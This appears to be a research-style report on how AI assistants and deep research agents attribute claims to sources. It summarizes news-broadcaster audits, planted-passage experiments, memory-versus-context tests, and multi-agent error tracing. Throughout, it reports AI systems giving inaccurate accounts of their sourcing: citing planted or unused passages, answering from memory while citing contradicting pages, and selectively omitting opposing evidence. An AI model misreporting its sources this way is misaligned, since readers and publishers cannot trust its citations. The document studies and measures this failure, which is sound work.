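
### What a false credit costs the outlet

An outlet that isn't credited for its own reporting may lose a reader's visit. It can also lose trust if it is credited with someone else's mistake. In UK research that the BBC published alongside the broadcasters' study, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. The EBU reports that people held both the AI company and the news brand responsible, because they thought a trusted organization should protect how others present its work.

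News outlets don't control the AI answers that cite them. In a response about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court quashed after he had spent 38 years in prison, ChatGPT said that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. It cited a BBC article that said the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it unfair to the police and thought it would have led to a complaint. The BBC couldn't have fixed the error by correcting its article, which was already right.

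Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% contained a significant inaccuracy about it. Public broadcasters are expected to be impartial, so wrongly crediting them with an opinion can be as damaging as crediting them with a false fact. Sweden's SVT objected strongly when Gemini listed it among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán.

Readers may not suspect that the assistant is at fault. In the same BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of under-35s. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports on a survey suggesting that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands cited. If so, a false credit could make a bad answer more believable and leave the named outlet with some of the blame.

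The 42% figure measures what people say they would do about a hypothetical error, and many of them might never notice a real one. It is better evidence that people partly blame the outlet than of how much trust the outlet would lose. News publishers have also sued over false attribution.

### The companies' replies

Of the AI companies in the Tow Center test, only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific results. OpenAI said that it helps 400 million weekly users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", and that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. It had used the same words a month earlier in a reply to the BBC's first study, quoted by DW, but with a figure of 300 million users. Microsoft said that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers, which doesn't answer the complaint about wrong credits.

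When the broadcasters' study came out in October 2025, Reuters asked the companies for comment. Its story, carried by The Express Tribune (2025), relied on earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce invented information. Perplexity's website advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes, but that figure doesn't measure sourcing.

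### Changes since the 2025 tests

The BBC's results offer the best comparison over time because the BBC had also tested the four assistants in December 2024. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% then to 37% in May and June 2025. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, and ChatGPT's and Perplexity's rates also fell, but Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

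The improvement is encouraging, especially since the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones. However, the second round's questions were probably easier, because the broadcasters had to choose them further in advance and fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The samples were also modest, at 362 and 237 answers.

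The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures come from older models, GPT-4o for ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash for Gemini, so the 72% figure and the gap between Gemini and its rivals may be out of date.

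In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the share of respondents who used AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

Two tests from August 2026 had mixed results on accuracy. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, in some cases even after it had published articles about them. Both tests checked whether the assistants repeated falsehoods, so they can't show whether Gemini still credits broadcasters with reporting that isn't theirs.

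## Planted-passage experiments: citing a page the model did not use

The audits of AI Overviews and news answers compared sentences with the pages they cited. That can show whether a page supports a sentence, but not whether the model used the page to write it. To test whether it did, researchers need to control what the model reads. They give it a fixed set of passages and record which ones it cites, then alter a passage and ask the same question again.

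### A definition of faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues proposed a formal definition in December 2024. Let *A* be the set of documents that a system retrieved for a question, *s* a statement in its answer, and *a* the document it cites for that statement. The citation is faithful if

1. *a* belongs to *A*,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that paper, applies the tests of support and causation to the whole claim, not just the words the citation is attached to. For example, an answer might say that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, but attach its citation only to the word "tallest". A page about skyscrapers also contains that word, but it doesn't support the claim.

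Nobody can see causal influence by reading an answer, so Wallat and colleagues derived two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

- If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from a different document or from memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

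Such tests are necessary because an answer that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a page that says so looks the same whether the model took the fact from the page or already knew it.

Editing a page may not show whether the model used the original. If researchers changed "Berlin" to "Bonn" and the model still answered Berlin, it might have answered from memory only because the page now looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues thought that testing the condition about edited pages would require a better view of the model's internal decisions, so they tested the condition about irrelevant documents instead.

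### The first planting test

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages and attached citations to particular words, usually a short phrase.
2. The team copied the cited words onto the end of a different passage.
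3. The model answered again with the altered passage in view.
4. The team checked whether it now cited that passage for the same words.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Command R+ answered Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2. The team then inserted the words "Carl Weathers" into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added that passage to the list. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage.

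| Where the team planted the words | Tests counted | Model cited the planted passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random passage | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The table leaves out the 30% to 37% of tests in which the original words didn't reappear in the new answer, because there was no matching citation to compare.

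Wallat and colleagues summarize their highest figure as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is too strong. The figure comes from one type of planting test, in which the team added matching words to a passage that already looked relevant, and it does not estimate how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. In the Apollo Creed example, the model kept its original citations, so it falsely credited Nixon's speech but still credited the right pages.

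Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages contained the answer. Given only the planted passage, Command R+ produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most planted passages did not contain the claim. But they had expected a rate near zero for the planted passages, and one of their explanations for the higher rate is that the pasted words acted as a hint.

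### Adding a control

A model might cite an altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore compared each test with a control that had no planted words. They calculated an attributable rate:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The effect of the planted words is the share of tests in which the model cites the passage with them, minus the share in which it cites the same passage without them.

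Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, as their base model. They prompted it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of another passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that mentions the role. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

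Their main test planted words in passages that the retriever had returned but the sentence had not cited.

| Question set | Citations that followed the planted words | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

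Khan and Bhuyan describe the rate on the three Wikipedia-based sets as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined total is 145 of 1,123, or closer to one in eight. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers, and they can't tell which of these differences explains it.

Qwen's 14.0% on Natural Questions is far below Command R+'s 57% on questions from the same set. The models and scoring rules differed, but the citation format may also have mattered. Command R+ could add the planted passage to its existing citations, whereas Qwen could give only one citation and had to drop the original to cite the planted passage.

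The control rate in the main test was zero by design. The researchers set the model to always choose the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same answer. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite that passage for that sentence. Commercial systems usually have some randomness, so tests on them need a measured control. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) reran a search agent running on GPT-5.4 with the same documents, and 15% of its decisions to cite or not cite a particular page changed.

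For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan swapped in a new passage as well as planting words, so they had to measure the control. Without planted words, the models they tested cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases overall. The attributable rates for the base model ranged from 2.1% to 10.8%.

The control made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 for its first sentence and passage 4 for its second. Researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 4, then look for a citation to passage 4 anywhere in the new answer. They will usually find one, because the second sentence already cited it. Counted this way, the control rate was 100%, since the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer already cited. The base model cited the planted passage in 79% to 90% of tests, but given that control rate,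 this is not by itself evidence of severe post-rationalization.

Subtracting the control gives −10 to −21 percentage points, but a rate that starts at 100% can only fall, so this doesn't mean that planting made the citations more faithful. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth, at 10.6%, had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the specific words they planted, so their 55% does not have this flaw, but they reported no control.

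### Rewarding only correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer and rewards a match. Other teams had used this method to train three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, from the same Qwen model.

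The training produced no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search followed the planted words more often than the base model on all four question sets, but only its 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was significant.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. That is half the base rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, so the study could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points. On RAGTruth the base rate was only 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible, but the larger sample there allowed a more precise comparison.

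The lack of improvement is plausible because training gives full credit to an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search, but not accurate citation. However, Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' searching and gave them fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30% for the base model. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own searches.

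Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, by penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute, since it doesn't need a judge model. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore odd endings without getting better at crediting its sources. Varying the position would reduce that risk.

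### What the planting tests can prove

The planting tests show that matching words can change which passage a model cites. They are weaker evidence that the model did not use its original source, because after planting, the cartoon summary does contain "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the summary could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and they have not checked by hand how often this is the reason.

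The model could have produced Ledger's name in several ways. It may have known the answer from training and then looked for a passage to match, which is post-rationalization. It may have read the answer in the passage about Ledger and then credited the wrong passage. Or the planted words may have prompted the answer, in which case the citation would be partly right about what the model used, even though a cartoon summary is poor support for the claim. The new citation looks the same in all three cases, so Khan and Bhuyan go too far when they say that the model did not use the cartoon passage.

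The test is also weak evidence about the citation in the original answer, which may have been faithful. A model can also pass the test despite post-rationalizing. In the Berlin example, a model that knows the capital might cite the page that states it most clearly both times, even after someone adds "Berlin" to a page about nightlife. The rates in these studies are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for post-rationalization in ordinary answers.

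Even so, a citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from if four stray words can redirect it. How far this applies to current commercial systems is uncertain, because Khan and Bhuyan tested only 7B models and Command R+, though larger, is old.

Selvam and Ghosh tested a more recent system, GPT-5.4. They took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and had the model rewrite its answer after changing the layout of one page. When that page used headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the model cited it 0.50 more times per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), up from an average of about 2.7. The model may have relied more on the structured page or merely cited it more often, and Selvam and Ghosh don't claim to know which.

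### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to testing the condition that Wallat and colleagues had left aside. They found a number, often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the new answer gave the false number, they counted it as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original number, they counted it as coming from the model's memory.

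When passages about the first iPhone were edited to give the date as 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. The answer was absurd, but the citations correctly showed where the date came from. When a date in passages about the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the model answered that the empire began in 1037 but still cited the passages that said 1866.

Across six openly available models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers still carried a citation, about the same rate as for answers that followed the passages, so a reader could not have used the presence of a citation to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

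The rates depended on how implausible the false date was. Most of the results come from dates that Abbas and colleagues moved by 18 to 40 years. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 8.2% with those dates, 4.6% when the change was only two to five years, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is good judgment, so Abbas and colleagues suggest that the test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence".

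Small mistakes in the set-up can also have large effects. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the right year. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Their results also show that a model can know an answer without relying on that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of these (87%). This is fairly reassuring about the model's use of its sources, but only for cases where the passages disagree with the model's memory. When they agree, which is more common, the test can't show whether the model relied on the passages or its memory.

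Abbas and colleagues also report that automated support checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. This failure is expected in ordinary use, where a post-rationalized citation can lead to a page that fully supports the claim. But the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good checker should have noticed. The result may reflect small checkers' poor handling of dates more than the limits of checking support.

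Researchers can also remove a source and measure how much worse the answer gets. *OmniTrace* (2026) compares the parts of the input a model cites with those a tracing tool identifies as the model writes. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the traced parts of documents had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of cited parts. The ratio was 3.1 for audio, and there was no difference for video. For another model, hiding the cited parts of videos had more effect than hiding the traced parts. The gap between cited and influential material therefore varies by model and medium.

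### Evidence from inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, a study from June 2026, examines what determines whether a model adds a citation. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a document that answered it or an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

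The citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. When the document mentioned Uganda, the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question carried a signal of the match, which later parts of the model used. Its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. The researchers conclude that a process running alongside the one that writes the answer may produce the citation, so a correct answer with a correct citation doesn't show that one led to the other.

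Name matching would help explain why Command R+ cited planted passages much more often when they were relevant to the question, since relevant passages probably shared names with the question. But it can't fully explain the Joker example, because the cartoon summary mentioned Batman and the Joker from the start, and the model cited it only after Khan and Bhuyan added the four words.

The study covers one small model, and most of its tests used a single document, so it explains the decision to cite better than the choice between several sources. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't establish how separate that process is from the one that produces the citation.

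Other work suggests that models keep some record of how they reached an answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple questions with a one-sentence document in view, then asked whether each answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. The reply always changed when they copied in the stored internal state from another run with the same question and answer but a different document.

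The models were therefore drawing on information left over from answering rather than rereading the document. This information might one day help systems report their sources more accurately, but it may show only that a suitable document was available. Afendulev and colleagues did not establish that the reports are generally reliable, and they included only runs in which the model had first given the expected reply.

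### When use matters to a reader who checks

If a reader only wants to confirm a date, it is enough that the cited page supports it. Whether the model used the page matters more when the citation is also supposed to tell the reader about other evidence.

Suppose a system retrieves five pages about a drug's safety, and four report a new warning. The model answers that the drug is safe, based on older advice from its training, and cites the fifth page because it agrees. A reader who checks the link will find support for the answer but learn little about what the five pages showed overall. A model that had worked only from that page could mislead the reader in the same way. The reader needs to see the other four pages, and proof that the model used the cited one would not provide them.

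Whether a system uses a page also affects whether its answer changes when the page does. If a hospital corrects a dose on its website, a system that works from the page should give the new dose. One that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the corrected page, much as Qwen did with the Seljuk Empire. A reader who relies on the hospital's name won't catch this unless they open the link and see that the page no longer supports the answer.

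Wallat and colleagues propose labeling answers that come from memory, which would require a reliable way to identify them. The best method Abbas and colleagues tested compares the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. Even with the model for which it worked best, at most 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory. The method mostly detects whether a model already had the answer in memory, but in their tests, models that did usually still answered from the passages.

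## Deep research reports: citation errors across a long chain of work

In the planting experiments, a model received a few passages and wrote a short answer. A deep research agent searches the web repeatedly, takes notes on what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents. Several models may share the work, and the one that writes the report may see only another model's notes, so it can cite a page it has never read.

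### From question to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe how the leading open-source systems divide the work among models, each of which they call an agent:

1. A planner, or the lead agent (the orchestrator), breaks the question into parts.
2. A searcher fetches pages and shortens them to excerpts or summaries.
3. A researcher writes notes on the results and cites the pages.
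4. The orchestrator merges the notes into a report and edits it.

Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because a claim or its citation can change each time one agent passes material to another. In one case, a researcher's note said that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings whatever their price, and cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The final report repeated the claim without the citation, which understated the claim's link to the letter. Another report took figures on central banks' reserves from one World Bank document but cited a different one, which overstated the figures' link to the cited document and understated their link to the actual source.

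### Two tables for each report

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, September 2025) audited nine AI services, four of them ordinary search modes and five deep research modes or close equivalents. The team asked each service 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

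The team split each answer into statements and built two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the service listed. One table shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it, cited or not. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement.

Suppose a report makes three statements and lists sources A, B and C.

| Statement | Sources it cites | Sources that support it |
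| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | B, C |
| 3 | C | A, B |

The report gives four citations, and there are six pairs in which a source supports a statement. Two pairs appear in both columns: statement 1 with source A, and statement 2 with source B.

citation accuracy = pairs in both columns / citations given = 2/4

citation thoroughness = pairs in both columns / supporting pairs = 2/6

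Overstated links lower accuracy, which is close to citation precision. Here, those links are the citation of A for statement 2 and of C for statement 3. Understated links lower thoroughness, and here they are the four supporting pairs that the report doesn't cite. Thoroughness differs from citation recall, which would be 2/3 here because two of the three statements have a citation that supports them.

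A low thoroughness score is not always a fault. If each statement cited exactly one supporting source, a reader could check the whole report, but its thoroughness would be only 3/6. Like precision and recall, thoroughness can't show whether the system used a source.

| Deep research mode | Statements per report | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Statements that no listed source supports |
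| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 141.6 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 52.7 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 30.1 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 23.9 | 40.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

The last column counts only statements relevant to the question. Gemini's accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives 40.3% in its text and 50.3% in its results table. The lower figure matches the bottom of the 40% to 80% range in the abstract.

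A longer process sometimes produced better citations. GPT-5's deep research mode scored far higher than its ordinary search mode, which scored 31.4% for accuracy and 17.9% for thoroughness.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, so 58% accuracy implies three or four accurate citations per report. But the other figures imply that only about one report in six contained a relevant statement with a supporting source. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it is a reason to be cautious about the last column.

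Another weakness is the judge, GPT-5, whose verdicts correlated only moderately with human verdicts (0.62) in 100 checks by hand. Measuring thoroughness also requires a verdict on every pair of statement and source. For a report with 142 statements and 18 sources, that is about 2,600 verdicts, or nearly 800,000 for 303 such reports. The paper mentions about 80,000 in all, too few to fill every table. In the later conference version of *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues add that they treat the judge's results as descriptive, not as ground truth. The scores are best read as a rough baseline for 2025.

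### More searching, weaker support

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who only glanced at a linked page would usually have found nothing wrong.

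The team then varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, mainly to search.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think that the models have trouble keeping facts from many sources separate. The scoring may also have contributed to the drop in support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it. If more searching led to longer passages, the software would have applied citations to more sentences that they weren't meant to support. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but support fell substantially for both models.

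Results differ on other benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system scored 65% for citation quality on *DRACO* (2026), a set of tasks based on real requests to Perplexity.

### Which agent made the error

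Developers can't tell from an overall score which part of a system to fix. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a way to find out and applied it to the open-source systems MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q.

They start with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but whose cited pages, if any, don't support it. They then compare the sentence with the material the orchestrator had when it wrote the report. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, works through four questions:

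1. Does that material fully support the sentence? If not, the orchestrator hallucinated at least part of it.
2. Is the cited part of the material enough to support it? If not, the orchestrator relied on something uncited.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the orchestrator dropped it.
4. Do the sentence's citations cover the sources behind the material it relies on? If not, they are insufficient.

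If the sentence passes all four checks, the orchestrator handled its material correctly. The judge then applies the same checks to the researcher's note and, if necessary, the searcher's summary, until it finds the error or reaches an original web page.

One AI-Q report said that the US Space Force planned to track objects between the Earth and the Moon and that the tracking data would go into shared databases. The claim about the databases came from a search summary and was in none of the pages summarized. A researcher agent accurately repeated the summary's claim in a note, and the orchestrator accurately repeated it in the report, keeping the note's citations to real articles.

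Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from every agent, as well as tracing errors back from the final reports. The two approaches gave very different pictures of AI-Q:

| Agent in AI-Q | Share of its sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

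The orchestrator made mistakes less often than the researcher but caused most of the errors that readers would see. One reason is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. Another is that the search for the source of each error starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator was the last agent at fault, and fixing the orchestrator alone might expose earlier mistakes.

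About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors from TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout. These were often precise statistics with links to sources that didn't contain them.

The results also depend on how the researchers assign sources to sentences. AI-Q's notes have numbered citations, so the judge can match them to particular sentences, even when the citation appears elsewhere in the section. MS-Agent's notes list their sources only as a group, so every sentence in a note receives the whole list. In TrajectoryKit, a sentence receives every page its researcher found.

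Hirsch and colleagues consider this generous because it makes a missing source less likely. That is true for the agent that wrote the note, but the effect can reverse at the next step. Suppose a note lists pages A, B and C, but one of its sentences comes only from A. If the orchestrator repeats that sentence and cites A, its citation is complete. The published rule still counts the citation as insufficient because it omits B and C. This could inflate the orchestrator's error rate and shift blame to it from earlier agents.

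Hirsch and colleagues applied a stricter rule to final reports. MS-Agent sometimes cited an internal note, with a label such as "Note: 02e74b", instead of a web address. The researchers ignored these labels because a reader can't follow them, even though the note might have led to a page that supported the claim.

Human annotators chose the same label as the judge for 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. The tracing covered only 20 questions per system, so the exact shares are uncertain.

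Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. Errors appeared in 0.9% of sampled sentences from MS-Agent's summaries of single pages, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries, which each covered several pages. The team therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Citation recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The standard errors for recall were three to four percentage points, so chance could explain some of the gain.

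### Accurate citations from a selective search

Tracing can find a claim that lost its source, but a report with no such errors can still mislead. Suppose three studies find that a four-day week raises workers' output, and seven find that it lowers output. An agent opens only the three favorable studies, describes each one correctly and concludes that research shows a benefit.

All three citations are accurate. Thoroughness is also 3/3, because the measure covers only the sources the report lists. But the report overstates how well the research as a whole supports its conclusion. A reader may assume the three studies are typical, and checking the links would not reveal the missing evidence, as in the earlier drug-safety example.

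*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to measure this. The researchers fix a pool of documents in advance and score each one from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it). In the example, the pool averages (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4, but the documents read average +1. This gap can grow during a search, because an early favorable result may lead the agent to look for similar ones and stop before it finds opposing ones.

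Xiao and colleagues tested a public research agent on 36 debate topics, each with a fixed pool of documents. They compared pairs of runs that started with the same query. One run ranked supporting documents higher, and the other ranked opposing documents higher. After two documents, the average scores in the paired runs differed by 0.58. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs used different queries.

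The average of the first two documents also pointed in a different direction from the pool in 49% of runs. This is weaker evidence of bias, because two documents are a tiny sample. If a pool were evenly split, two documents chosen at random would both be on the same side about half the time. Ranking had a smaller effect on medical questions, averaging about 0.24 in one set and 0.04 in another.

The team's correction starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. It then adjusts the pool's predicted average using the documents that the agent read. For a search of fixed length, the basic formula is

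estimate = *M* + average of (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p*)

where *M* is the average prediction for the pool, *Y* the actual score of a document the agent read, *m* its predicted score, *N* the number of documents in the pool, and *p* the probability that the search would choose that document. Dividing by *p* gives less weight to documents that the search favored. The final version applies only half of the adjustment, because a few documents can make it unstable.

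On the debate topics, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone had an error of 0.24, so they account for most of the improvement. The method also needs a complete list of documents and a record of the selection probabilities, neither of which exists for an ordinary web search. The pool's average isn't necessarily correct, since it gives weak and strong studies equal weight.

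Many reports on debate questions in the 2025 audit were one-sided. The share that lacked either supporting or opposing statements ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 94.8% for Copilot's. Many questions assumed an answer, so the agents may have searched selectively, left out evidence they had found, or answered the question as asked.

### A trail for every claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents keep an audit trail for each claim. The trail would link the claim to exact passages through the intermediate reasoning, and record whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. Software would check these links as the agent worked. In the Space Force case, such a check could have flagged the search summary before other agents repeated it.

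They suggest four measures of a good trail:

- the share of claims with a complete path back to a source
- the share of citations whose source supports the claim
- the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses
- the average time an expert needs to verify a claim

The third would expose a report whose agent found contrary studies and ignored them. It would not help with the four-day-week report, because it compares only sources the agent retrieved, and that agent never opened the other seven.

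Critics object that the trails would be expensive to store and that constant checking would slow the agent down, so they prefer ordinary logs, which are cheap to collect. Rasheed and colleagues reply that logs record what an agent did but not which evidence supports a claim, and that finding errors later costs more. They state that automated checks could take milliseconds per claim, but they have not built and timed a complete system. The checks would also depend on judge models that make mistakes, and an agent could post-rationalize the reasoning it writes down.

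Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software to extract the records of each of the three systems. Their annotators took about ten minutes per sentence, even with all the orchestrator's material in one document, because they had to find the relevant passages themselves. At that rate, checking all 142 statements in an average GPT-5 report would take almost 24 hours. A trail that led straight to the passage should cut that time considerably, but a person would still have to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

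## Search logs: pages retrieved but never credited

An audit trail for every claim would be expensive to build. A search log is simpler because it only lists the pages a system retrieved for an answer, and several companies already provide one to developers. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared such logs with the citations in 13,929 answers from 11 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They estimated that, for a standard question, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar each left about three relevant pages uncited, while OpenAI's GPT-4o left almost none. But much of this difference probably comes from what each company includes in its logs.

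### Counting uncited pages

Strauss and colleagues used answers from March and April 2025 from Search Arena, a website that showed people two anonymous models' answers to the same question and let them vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Search Arena* how they collected the conversations and released them with the models' logs. The models ran through APIs, the interfaces developers use to build on them, so their answers may differ from those in the companies' own apps.

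For each answer, the team calculated

attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited

The researchers treated every page in the log as relevant and visited. They excluded invented citations, where a number in the text leads to no source. They also excluded links to pages missing from the log, even if those pages exist.

Suppose a search log lists pages A, B, C and D. The answer cites A and B, includes a citation number that leads to no source, and links to a real page, E, that isn't in the log. Only A and B count as cited, so the gap between pages retrieved and pages cited is 4 − 2 = 2. Counting all four citations would make the gap 4 − 4 = 0 and hide the fact that C and D were never cited.

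An answer with no logged pages always has an attribution gap of zero. The measure also counts every uncited page in the log, regardless of what the page contains, whereas citation thoroughness, from the audit of deep research reports, counts an uncited source only if it supports a statement.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
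| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
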